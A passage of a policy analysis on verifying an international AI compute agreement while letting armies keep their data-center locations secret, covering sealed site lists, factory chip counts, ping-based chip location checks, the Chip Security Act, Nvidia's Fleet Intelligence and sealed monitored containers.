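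A forbidden run of 96 days leaves room for about three monthly rounds but only one quarterly round. Monthly rounds would require 240 openings a year, more than the number of sites on the list. An army that never moved its hardware could not accept that for long.

The army can move trucks and containers overnight but not a hall with its own substation, so it could move the work instead. After an inspection, it could hand the exposed hall to a civilian user and continue the work at another site on the list. This would be cheaper than moving the machines, but it only works if the halls are secure enough for military data and someone has spare capacity.

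Moving hardware helps only against an enemy that is slow to find it. The Office of Technology Assessment made this point about the MX missile, whose crews could have reshuffled the whole force in 9 to 12 hours. A reshuffle would have restored secrecy if Soviet spies had needed years to find the missiles, but moving them would not have helped if a sensor could find them within hours.

It also gives a cheat the chance to drive undeclared chips out of a site just before a visit and claim the move was permitted. In their example, Philippe and colleagues avoid this by having North Korea agree not to move anything between sites, with satellites used to check for traffic. A compute agreement could instead ban moves only from the moment China seals a new list until the inspectors finish. China would have to hand over the new code before the draw, or it could change the list after learning which entries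 it had to open. If each new code also includes the previous one, as the researchers suggest, China could not later deny or replace an old list.

### Chips that are on no list

Inspectors could open all 200 entries on the sealed list, find every one correct and still miss a warehouse with 30,000 chips that China never declared. An open registry could have the same omission. A challenge can expose an undeclared site only if someone already suspects that location.

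*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), separates the task of showing that the declared uses of AI chips are allowed from the task of showing that there are no undeclared uses. The second task has two parts. The verifier must account for everything that known data centers do and establish that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. A sealed list with random visits helps with known sites but not with hidden ones.

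Baker and colleagues would look for hidden hardware using several methods, including whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. These methods need no new technology, and the military doesn't have to disclose any locations. But nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A military unit with a few hundred chips may have only a handful of such people, all used to keeping secrets. The paper treats satellite images as a less robust supplement to these methods.

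The RAND researchers try to catch only uses that involve thousands of chips for several months. This makes unlisted chips a more manageable problem, since a verifier does not have to find every one.

### Following chips from the factory to their owners

If inspectors count chips at the factory and track them afterwards, as Scher and Thiergart propose, the verifier has a total to compare with the sealed list.

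Suppose inspectors at the factories have counted 1,030,000 chips delivered to China. China's list contains a million, and inspectors have watched 20,000 broken ones being shredded. The remaining 10,000 unexplained chips could complete the forbidden training run in the running example in about 290 days. To be sure that such a run takes more than a year, the verifier has to keep the unexplained chips below about 7,900, or 0.8% of the total, which would demand unusually good bookkeeping. A 3% error in the records could hide 30,000 chips, enough to complete the run in 96 days.

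The factory records also allow better sampling, because the verifier can draw serial numbers from the factory's list instead of China's and ask China to produce those chips. If 30,000 of a million recorded chips are missing, 100 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. China could put the missing numbers into a false entry, but inspectors would arrive and find the chips weren't there. However, 100 draws could reveal the locations of about 80 of the 200 sites unless China brought the chosen chips to the inspectors.

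For an army, the risky part is the journey from the factory to the site, because inspectors who follow a shipment to the door learn the address that the sealed list was meant to hide. Under the MX plan, satellites could track each missile into its cluster but not into its shelter. Inspection of chips could stop at a similar boundary, the factory gate. Inspectors would record the serial numbers there, and China would add them to its sealed list within an agreed time. The other side would then know that each chip was on the list, but not where the chip was.

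Missiles are much easier to follow than chips, though. An MX with its launcher would have weighed 500,000 pounds and needed a special road, while a smuggler can carry AI chips in a suitcase. Serial numbers can also be forged, so inspectors would need tags or built-in keys that are hard to copy. Scher and Thiergart therefore consider smuggling one of the main threats to the method. They think the method would be easier to use if fewer countries had large numbers of AI chips, for instance because of export controls, since the agreement would then depend on fewer governments.

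China and the United States would both have to open their own factories to inspectors, including any that make chips for the armed forces. START shows that a great power can accept this kind of monitoring for weapons much more sensitive than processors. Inspectors at the gate would learn how many chips a country makes, which it might prefer to keep secret, but not where its army uses them. Chips from a hidden factory would go uncounted, but a factory would be much harder to hide than a data center because making advanced chips requires rare machines from very few suppliers.

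The factory count leaves out chips made before it began. Each year of monitored production makes these chips a smaller share of the total, but it does not reduce the number needed for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart therefore include tracking existing chips among the preparations governments need to start early.

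## Chips that report their own location

A verifier can learn from factory records how many chips a country received, but not whether the chips are still there. Inspectors could visit the chips to check, but they would learn where each one is. A chip that responds to signals over a network can provide some of the same assurance from a distance, and its owner has some control over how much the response reveals. Companies and lawmakers are developing this method to catch smugglers, so most of the evidence about it comes from exported chips.

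### How a reply time limits distance

The method uses a landmark server, which is a computer at a known place, and a root of trust, which is the secret key inside the chip. A check, often called a ping, has four steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a challenge, which is a new random number, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its key.
3. The chip sends the signature back.
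4. The server stops the timer and confirms that the signature came from that chip's key.

Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the signature in advance and send it from a machine closer to the server. The signal has to cover the distance to the chip twice, so

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose the reply arrives after 12 milliseconds. Light travels 300,000 kilometers per second, so the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.012 ÷ 2 = 1,800 km away. Light travels about 200,000 kilometers per second in ordinary optical fiber, which reduces the limit to 1,200 km. Both limits assume that nobody has extracted the chip's key.

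The right limit depends on whom the verifier is checking. A smuggler will probably use an ordinary internet line, so the 1,200 km limit is reasonable. A state could build a chain of radio links, which carry signals at nearly the full speed of light, so only the 1,800 km limit is safe.

Assuming an even lower speed, to account for internet detours and delays in network equipment, can make a verifier underestimate how far away a chip could be. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that a cheater could use private fiber and fast connections to make a chip look closer than it is. For example, suppose a verifier has found that each millisecond of round-trip time usually corresponds to 70 km. If a reply took 12 milliseconds, the verifier would place the chip within 840 km, although a direct fiber could have carried the same reply from 1,200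 km away.

Several landmarks can narrow the area. Suppose two servers 2,000 km apart each receive a reply from the chip within 12 milliseconds over fiber. Each reply alone puts the chip in a circle of about 4.5 million square kilometers. The two circles overlap in an area 400 km wide and about 1,330 km long, which covers roughly 360,000 square kilometers, about the size of Germany. One server near the chip narrows the area more than two distant ones, since a reply within 1 millisecond puts the chip within 100 km of the server, in a circle about the size of Belgium.

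### What an operator can hide

An operator can delay a chip's reply to a server's ping but cannot make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. A ping can therefore prove that a chip is within a certain distance of the server, but not that it is farther away.

An army could keep its sites secret by delaying the chips' replies. Suppose a military data center is 300 km from the landmark and could reply in 4 milliseconds. The operator delays every reply so that it reaches the server exactly 12 milliseconds after the server sent its challenge. The server would record the same time if the data center were 50 km or 1,000 km away. The verifier learns only that the chip is within 1,800 km of the landmark, an area of about 10 million square kilometers, slightly larger than China.

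The padding has to make every reply take the same total time. Random delays would protect much less, because an analyst could collect replies for a year and keep only the fastest, which would have hardly any added delay. If the reply times of 30,000 chips rose and fell together, the analyst could also infer that the chips share a building and how many it holds.

Even a padded reply shows that the chip is within a certain circle around the server. Replies to several servers reveal more, because the chip must be where all the circles overlap. An agreement would therefore have to limit how many servers can challenge the same chip. The army would also need to send its replies through a distant gateway, because the data center's network address could reveal its location regardless of the delay.

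The harm from revealing which region a chip is in depends on how the army has spread its sites. In the earlier example, an army that hid 20 sites among 200 positions kept 18.4 of them on average. Suppose pings show which of three regions each military chip is in. If one in ten positions in every region holds a real site, the enemy has learned nothing useful, and an average of 18.4 sites still survive. But if all 20 sites are in one region with 67 positions, the enemy can ignore the other 133, and an average of only 15.2 survive.

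### When a region is enough

Enforcing export rules mostly requires knowing which country a chip is in. If a landmark in Singapore receives a reply from a chip within 12 milliseconds, the chip is not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. The verifier does not need to tell Singapore from Malaysia if both are permitted.

The check has to be much tighter near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a chip's reply to a landmark in Hanoi would have to arrive in under a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign it. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest dense networks of landmarks near places where smuggling is likely. The kind of padding that hides a military site would make such a check useless.

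Verifying an agreement on training runs requires more than knowing which region the chips are in. If the warehouse with 30,000 hidden chips in the running example were 100 km from a declared data center, the chips could answer every padded ping on time and appear to be in that data center. The pings would show that the chips exist and have not left the region, but not that anyone is monitoring their work.

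Better timing would not easily solve this. In fiber, an extra 1 km of distance adds 10 microseconds to the round-trip time, so to tell neighboring buildings apart, a verifier would need to know the signing time that precisely. It would also need a landmark close to each declared site, which means knowing the address. The exception is a landmark that travels with the hardware and measures only how close the two are.

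Pings are therefore better for checking whether an exported chip is still in the licensed country, the first question in the earlier table of what verifiers need to know, than for confirming how many chips are at a site. They could support a declared national total, because each signature comes from a different chip and the replies can be padded. Someone would still have to check which chips are in monitored facilities.

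### From workshop to product

In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) draw on an August 2024 workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They expect location checks to help chip owners prove cheaply that they still have their chips. Governments might then feel less need to extend export controls to countries that are neither allies nor adversaries. But they also warn that the hardware may have to withstand physical attacks by states, and that careless designs could leak owners' secrets. Both problems would matter far more for military chips than for chips owned by a cloud company in Malaysia.

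Avellar and Grunewald look for methods that the United States could deploy within about a year. They rate delay-based checks as highly effective and not invasive, and estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100. The checks work only once a chip is running and connected, so if a chip disappears on the way from the factory, the only sign is the lack of a response.

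Signatures can also expose a dummy server that might pass an ordinary inspection, because it cannot answer a challenge that requires the real chip's key. The paper describes a case from 2026, when American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used non-working copies of servers, with genuine-looking labels and serial numbers, to deceive inspectors after the real ones had left.

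These ratings apply to catching companies and smugglers. Avellar and Grunewald consider a method useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if a determined cheat can still get around it. That standard is sensible for export controls, where each intercepted shipment helps, but weak for an agreement between great powers. A state could spend many times the cost of the whole landmark network on defeating it.

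Nvidia already sells a product based on the same principle. Its Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that Nvidia said on November 30, 2026, that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use the software.

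The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which shows that it can run at scale, but not how well it would detect attempts to deceive it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will also inspect equipment at customers' sites, but has not disclosed penalties for customers that refuse to comply.

### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers want to require such checks on exported chips. In May 2025 Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before they were exported. It would also have let the department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user.

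The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *Chip Security Act*. The new version was milder. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that it did not require companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch, and accepted some existing business practices as security mechanisms.

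Huizenga then proposed adding the measure to the annual defense bill. His June text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism could be any of the following:

- periodic audits or inventories at the user's site
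- regular statements from a trusted company, usually American, that it still controls all its chips
- pings through a trusted landmark server
- another method that the department considers good enough

The department may choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. The text does not direct it to require an off switch or physical changes to the hardware, and it exempts chips inside the United States. But the department may keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. The amendment also orders the Secretary of Defense to report each year on how the Chinese army's Rocket Force, which operates the country's land-based missiles, uses AI, so Chinese military officers who read the text would probably doubt that Congress cared only about smuggling.

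The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, objected in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Its decision three weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes Foster's account more believable.

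The bill gained support after reports about the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how these reports led to demands for stricter export controls. Megaspeed faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China, but says it complies with export laws.

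On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defense bill, according to unnamed people quoted by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They said the bill had changed little, but negotiators had not yet released the final text. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, as it has every year for decades.

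Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who backs the act, said exported chips should be "tagged so we can tell what country" they go to. A padded ping could provide that, at least away from borders. The optional record of locations and users would reveal much more. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Laiba Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, argues that the record should be compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty. It probably would, but a government that expected such a treaty to include its army's chips would have a reason to reject the record.

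Foster also plans a stricter proposal for 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a license to run. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) notes that the current act would locate diverted chips but not disable them. Licensing could in principle replace tracking, as Scher and Thiergart suggested, but no army would want to depend on a license that a rival could refuse to renew.

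### Security objections

A location check adds software to the chip and requires an outside connection. If the software has a flaw, an attacker might exploit it to find the chip or break into the computer that contains it. Government agencies and armed forces buy many of the same chips as companies, so one flaw could affect all of them.

Designers can reduce this risk by keeping the software small. Avellar and Grunewald propose limiting the interface between the part that answers challenges and the rest of the chip. The June text of the act requires officials to consider whether later security mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities. Its exemption for chips inside the United States helps less than it seems to, because a manufacturer may install the same software on every chip it makes. A mutual agreement could not include that exemption, since China would expect American chips to answer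 the same challenges as its own.

Many military computers are also air-gapped, meaning that they have no connection to outside networks, so they cannot answer pings. An army could reasonably refuse to connect them, because a connection would give hackers a way in and would allow a compromised chip to send out stolen data disguised as part of its reply.

The act avoids the problem by allowing audits or company statements instead of pings. Avellar and Grunewald describe another method that needs no network. An inspector picks serial numbers at random, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a place such as an American embassy, where staff check and return them. The deadline limits how far away a chip could have been, as the reply time does for a ping. But a courier can cross all of China in two days, so the inspector would learn little more than roughly which country the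 chips were in.

Removing a few chips should not disrupt a data center much. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing center, about 0.45% a year needed replacement because of faults. An army would have to change some details, however. The paper suggests using commercial delivery companies so that the owner cannot easily ship a chip from a forbidden place, but those companies would record the pickup address. An army might also refuse to reinstall a chip that a rival had handled, in which case it would lose a chip with each check.

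A third objection is that the buyer may not trust the chip's maker. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. It said American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and that American experts had claimed Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The regulator published no technical evidence that the H20 reported its location.

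China may have had commercial reasons to make the accusation, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. But a government can keep foreign chips out of its military data centers without proof that they contain trackers. Fleet Intelligence appeared only five months later, which will not have reassured Beijing. It was optional at the time, however, and runs as separate software on the customer's servers.

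An operator can protect itself against a hidden tracker by putting its own device between the chips and the outside network. The device would let challenges in and signatures out, hold each reply until the agreed time, and block everything else. It would not stop a chip from sabotaging the computer it runs in. For a mutual agreement, both governments would also have to examine the design of the parts that produce the signatures, and China would need an equivalent for the Huawei chips it increasingly uses. Neither government has agreed to any of this.

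### Who keeps the records

A verifier can notice that a chip has stopped answering only if someone keeps a record of each ping. Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department could keep these records. Nvidia keeps them for Fleet Intelligence, because the software sends its data to a cloud service that the company runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during government audits.

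A central database of this kind would be worth stealing. How much harm a theft would do depends on what the database contains.

| What the record contains for each chip | What a thief would learn |
|---|---|
| Whether a padded reply arrived in time | The chip was in the agreed region on that date |
| Unpadded reply times to several landmarks | A smaller area, which chips share a building, and when they moved |
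| Address and current user | Where to attack and whose work would stop |

A single theft of a record like the one in the last row would help an attacker as much as the full registry did in the earlier example, where the number of surviving sites fell from 18.4 to 4.

The safest approach is to avoid collecting the information at all. A rival that runs a landmark can promise to delete the exact reply times and keep only a yes or no, but the army cannot confirm that it did. If the operator pads the replies before they leave the country, the army does not have to rely on that promise. The government being checked could keep any addresses that the agreement requires and give the other side only a cryptographic commitment to them, as with the sealed list of data centers.

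Even a yes-or-no reply can help an attacker if it arrives quickly. After a missile strike, the attacker could challenge thousands of chips and estimate from the missing replies how much of the army's computing it had destroyed. The army could avoid this by answering at a time it chose each month. The verifier would lose little from the delay, since a padded ping could not detect a secret training run anyway. In a war the army would probably stop answering altogether, and the agreement should state whether that counts as a violation.

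## Sealed containers whose position the inspector never learns

A rival can learn from a padded ping that a chip is somewhere in a large region, but not what it is doing or whether anyone is monitoring it. Inspectors could learn much more if they examined the hardware, helped seal it in a box and then let the army take the box away. Signals from the box would later show whether it was still closed and what the chips inside had done.

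*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes how sealed containers might work for military hardware. It finds that governments could verify many agreements on AI without speculative advances in technology, and could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. The sealed containers are an exception, which the researchers call "highly speculative" and recommend exploring further.

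### From joint inspection to a secret site

The researchers call such a box a containerized data center. In the running example, China could set one up as follows:

1. China brings chips, servers and a standard shipping container to a hardware verification facility, a site that Chinese and American experts have both inspected and now guard together.
2. Experts from both countries examine the hardware and record what is there and how it is wired.
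3. They fit sensors that would register any attempt to reach the hardware, then seal the container or a layer inside it.
4. They start a data stream in which chips, network switches and sensors send regular reports, each signed with its own secret key.
5. China moves the container wherever it likes. The data stream reaches the United States through China's own network.
6. If the stream stops for longer than the agreement allows, China has to bring the container back for another inspection.

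The two sides have to inspect together because neither can trust tests the other carries out alone. If American engineers tested a Chinese server in a closed laboratory, China could not rule out that they had altered it. If Chinese engineers then took the server away to check, the Americans would have the same worry. Taking turns in a random order might solve this, but only if the tests were quick and cheap.

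In a joint inspection, the inspectors can confirm that the container holds a certain number of chips of a known model, with no radio transmitter or undeclared storage beside them. But they can't rule out hidden functions in the chips themselves, because an advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to map them all without destroying the chip. The inspectors therefore have to monitor everything that passes through the container's wall.

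The sensors could include cameras, microphones, radar and accelerometers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more drastic reaction to tampering, in which the enclosure wipes the key that its chips use to sign reports. The enclosure could also disable the chips permanently by blowing microscopic fuses on them. According to the companion paper, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an enclosure could surround a single chip, a rack or something larger. Enclosures that only leave evidence of tampering could be useful where someone can inspect the hardware later and does not need to stop misuse immediately. For a container that travels by truck, wiping the key seems safer than destroying the chips, since a hard bump might set off the sensors.

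After the container leaves, the United States continuously knows where the chips are inside it, and can know this down to the rack. It doesn't know where the container itself is, so nobody can use this information to aim a missile at the chips.

China controls the network, so it can keep the containers' locations secret by delaying the reports by a fixed time and sending them through a distant gateway, as with padded pings. It could also block the reports, but the United States would notice.

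### Showing what the chips did

An intact seal does not show what work is going on inside the container. The Oxford researchers therefore propose attaching equipment to the container's connection. This equipment would create cryptographic commitments to the data passing in and out and send them to the verifier. The army would keep the data but could no longer change it unnoticed.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that could do this for an AI data center without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The device taps every wire that carries information between the computers and the outside world, and removes hidden messages that a cheater might encode in the timing of signals or in the address information attached to data. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as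 a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts.

The army later opens some of its records at a neutral data center, preferably in a third country. Both governments inspect this facility and control it together, so that normally nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. A check could run as follows:

1. The verifier picks some of the commitments at random.
2. The army delivers the matching records in encrypted form.
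3. The facility's computers decrypt the records and confirm that they match the commitments.
4. The computers repeat part of the work. For a training run, they can start from one saved version of the model, rerun the next steps and compare the result with the next saved version.
5. A program tests whether the work broke the agreement.
6. Both governments learn the result, and the facility erases the records.

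If a container spent 96 days of a year on a forbidden training run, about 26% of its hours would be incriminating. A verifier who checked ten randomly chosen hours would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% of the hours were incriminating, the verifier would need to check about 300 hours, or 3% of the year, for the same chance. The rest of the army's records could stay closed, provided that the checks can identify forbidden work.

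The facility's computers would use confidential computing, a chip feature that protects data while a program is working on it and lets outsiders verify which program is running. Nvidia's H100 already has it. Computer parts can already prove that they are genuine and have the latest security updates, as the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains. But someone with physical access to the machines might defeat these protections, so both sides would guard the building. Each might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if an attack on the building began.

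Software cannot settle every dispute. In a serious dispute, human assessors might examine some of the records and report only a yes or a no, perhaps by raising a flag visible from outside. Nobody can erase an assessor's memory, so the Oxford researchers consider restrictions on assessors ranging from a ban on certain jobs to years of living in isolation. They doubt the strictest version would be workable in most cases.

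They think governments could start building neutral data centers immediately, but they write that some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. An army would send its records to a data center that every major intelligence agency would want to break into.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft published by MIRI, recommends carrying out the checks inside the prover's data center so that confidential data never leaves it. Three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, would examine the same records and release a result only if all three agreed. This arrangement suits a large data center with a known address. For hidden containers, the verifier's equipment and guards would have to come to each secret site, so sending the records to a shared facility makes more sense.

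Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually remove the need to send records anywhere, but they are still slow. The draft cites a system that took 803 seconds (over 13 minutes) on one Nvidia A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had correctly processed 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), equivalent to a few pages of text.

### Taking sampled chips to the inspectors

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) had earlier proposed a way to keep inspectors out of secret data centers without using sealed containers. The verifier picks chips at random from a list of all those a country owns, and the country takes them to a neutral site for inspection. The chips usually sit in servers that are easy to remove, and the owner can take out sensitive parts such as storage drives first.

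Inspectors need evidence of what each chip has been doing. Shavit proposes firmware, the basic software built into a device, that interrupts the chip at random times, copies whatever part of the AI model is in its memory, and stores a commitment to that copy. If inspectors find such a commitment, the owner must produce the records of the training run it came from. The two sides check these records on a small, isolated cluster that both trust, the forerunner of the neutral data center.

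Suppose 30,000 of China's million chips pass the training threshold in the running example and continue for another month. If each chip stores a commitment every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of storing at least one in that month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 2.9% chance of carrying evidence, and inspecting 80 chips gives the verifier a 90% chance of finding some. Shavit assumes that an inspector could examine at least 1,000 chips a year, so one inspector could examine 80 a month.

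An army might find this easier to accept than a container that reports continuously. A chip can store the commitments internally, so it needs no outside connection. The army still has to send its chips somewhere foreigners will handle them, but it can hide where the chips came from if nobody tracks the delivery.

The main obstacle is the firmware, which *Verification for International AI Governance* describes as speculative and not yet available. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023. Many of these lack the security features the firmware would need, and Shavit warns that it may be impossible to add them. Checking the training records is also an unsolved problem. Researchers have found ways to fool an early method that reran selected stretches of training.

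The Oxford researchers credit Shavit as the main inspiration for much of their work. With the container, inspectors see all the hardware before it is moved to a secret location, whereas in Shavit's proposal they see a few pieces afterwards. The container also works with chips that have no special firmware, because the monitoring equipment surrounds them.

### How many containers an army would need

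The Oxford report does not give the number of chips a container would hold. Nvidia sells racks of 72 AI chips and groups eight racks, or 576 chips, into a standard unit, according to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). At about 60 centimeters each, the eight racks would take up less than five meters of a 12-meter container, leaving some room for pumps and network equipment.

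The table shows the estimated requirements for 100,000 chips, assuming that each rack draws 125 kilowatts and that a diesel generator burns a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour. Cooling equipment would add to both figures.

| Racks in each container | Chips | Power | Containers for 100,000 chips | Diesel per container per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 125 kW | 1,389 | 750 liters |
| 4 | 288 | 500 kW | 348 | 3,000 liters |
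| 8 | 576 | 1 MW | 174 | 6,000 liters |

MIRI assumes a price of $4 million per rack. The chips and servers in an eight-rack container would then cost $32 million, and the whole fleet about $5.6 billion.

Dividing the hardware among containers protects it even if an attacker learns where they are. The 20 weapons in the earlier example would destroy only about 9% of the 174 containers. But a thin steel box is easier to destroy than a concrete hall, so cheap drones might be enough to do it.

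A one-megawatt container is also less mobile than it looks. Nearly all the power turns into heat, which chillers outside the container have to remove. Chillers that size look ordinary beside a hospital or a hotel but would stand out in an empty field. Running the container on diesel would require regular visits from fuel trucks, which might attract attention. The army would probably prepare more sites with power and cooling than it had containers, and move the containers among them. A single-rack container would be much easier to hide, but the army would need eight times as many.

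Containers of this size are well suited to inference. According to MIRI, a single rack has enough memory for more than two copies of the largest leading models. Eight racks could answer users at thousands of tokens per second per chip through a modest outside connection of less than 10 gigabits per second. An army could therefore run a very capable model in one container to summarize intelligence reports or plan supply routes.

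Large training runs need much faster connections between racks. At the ratio of computing to power estimated earlier for Colossus 2, one megawatt provides about as much compute as 1,180 H100s. A one-megawatt container would need 6.7 years for the forbidden run in the running example, while 26 could finish it in 96 days. If the containers stood side by side, they would draw 26 megawatts in one place, enough for satellites to detect. If the army scattered them, the agreement could limit the speed of their connections, but MIRI warns that a cheat could train over much slower links with only a moderate loss of efficiency.

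### What the data stream could give away

The tamper sensors record conditions in and around the container, and these partly depend on where it is. A verifier might be able to work out the container's position by comparing the readings with events elsewhere. Padding the network delay would not prevent this, because the clues would be in the readings.

*Verification for International AI Governance* suggests several remedies. The army could shield the container against outside sounds and electromagnetic signals, and the two sides could agree on sensors that record less detail. Equipment inside the container could blur the exact timing of events. The readings could go only to programs that report whether anyone has tampered with the container, and the army could examine the programs' code beforehand. The researchers don't expect any of these to work perfectly, but think they might reduce the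 risk enough for an agreement.

Less detailed readings also make careful tampering harder to detect. The sensors might need to distinguish a drill from a passing truck, which is harder with only an hourly average. The two governments would have to test the sensors together to see whether any setting could detect a break-in without revealing the location.

Shielding may help both sides. MIRI's study of side channels examines how a data center's owner might send hidden messages without using the monitored cables, for instance by radio or through power lines or cooling water. To limit this traffic to a few kilobits per second, MIRI proposes metal enclosures, filters, sensors and jamming, at an estimated cost of $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks. At 5 kilobits per second, smuggling out a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. A metal wall that keeps radio signals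 in would also keep many out, so readings inside should depend less on the container's surroundings.

### Lost contact and repairs

The Oxford report leaves open how long a container may go without contact before the army has to bring it back. If the limit is too short, ordinary network failures will cause frequent recalls. If each of the 174 containers exceeded the limit twice a year, there would be 348 recalls a year, almost one a day.

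Recalls use up computing time and could also expose the containers. Both governments know where the hardware verification facility is, so a rival could watch it and try to follow each container to its next site. The rival might also disrupt the army's network to force many containers into the open at once. The army could make tracking harder by choosing a facility near a busy port and sending out identical empty containers alongside the real ones.

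A longer limit would reduce these risks but would give a cheat more time to open the container and alter the hardware. The lost hours of monitoring matter less, because 576 chips can't do much training in a day. The sensors could keep recording during a failure and send their signed readings afterwards. These readings would be good evidence unless the army had also tampered with the sensors.

Repairs raise a similar problem, because a technician who opened the container would break the seal. An inspector could watch the work, but only by going to the secret site or having the container brought back. The Oxford researchers suggest installing spare capacity and letting the container lose performance gradually as parts fail.

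Chip failures alone should be manageable. The supercomputing center mentioned earlier had to replace 0.45% of its GPUs each year. At that rate, the container would lose two or three of its 576 chips a year, or about 2% of them after five years. Newer chips may fail more often, and a broken pump could shut down the whole container. The builders would therefore want to install duplicate pumps and put as much of the cooling and power equipment as possible outside the seal, where the army could repair it freely.

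### What armed forces would agree to record

An army might accept the seal and still refuse to record what its chips compute. A complete record could include targets, intelligence sources and war plans, and the army would have to send some of it to a neutral data center. The Oxford researchers doubt that governments could always obtain such detailed records of military computing, but they think less specific or aggregate data could still be very useful.

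*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes an agreement that permits only approved models and forbids certain uses of them. It argues that the total computing a country uses for training would reveal little about whether the country follows such rules, so the draft requires evidence that identifies each individual piece of work.

The disagreement is largely about what the agreement would restrict. The agreement in the running example limits only large training runs. A verifier could learn a lot about those from the number of containers, the speed of their connections and the amount of data that passes between them, without knowing what officers ask a model. If the agreement also banned certain military uses of AI, the army would have to open much more of its records and would be much more likely to refuse.

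Delaying disclosure could make detailed records more acceptable. An army could commit to a record now and open it a year later, when the operation it describes was over. But the verifier would then learn of a violation a year late, which is more than enough time to finish a 96-day run. Delayed disclosure is therefore better suited to checking past conduct than to giving early warning.

### Whether a seal can replace a guard

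Nobody appears to have built a sealed container of this kind, and later designs have tended to use guarded buildings. MIRI's working draft treats guards, access controls and inspections as prerequisites and does not rely on seals or built-in keys alone. According to the draft, full protection against tampering by a highly capable state is unlikely in the near future, if it is possible at all. MIRI's study of hidden signals also assumes a guarded facility with unannounced inspections.

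Neither work discusses hidden containers, but a serious objection to them follows from both. Because inspectors are kept away from the secret site, an army that wanted to cheat could work on the seal unobserved. It could buy the same equipment, practice on copies for years and open the real container only after finding a method that worked.

The Oxford proposal relies on many independent protections. The chips, switches and sensors each have their own keys, and the army would have to defeat all of them without setting off an alarm. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest nesting enclosures designed by rival blocs, so that each country can rely on its own layer. Alternatively, each side could build the enclosures for the other side's chips. They warn that physical defenses are much harder to verify than software, and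 that existing ones may not be good enough for such high-stakes agreements.

An army would also have to worry about what a rival had built into the enclosure. Joint inspection should catch an ordinary tracking device. For better assurance, the two sides could make more enclosures than they need, choose some at random and take them apart.

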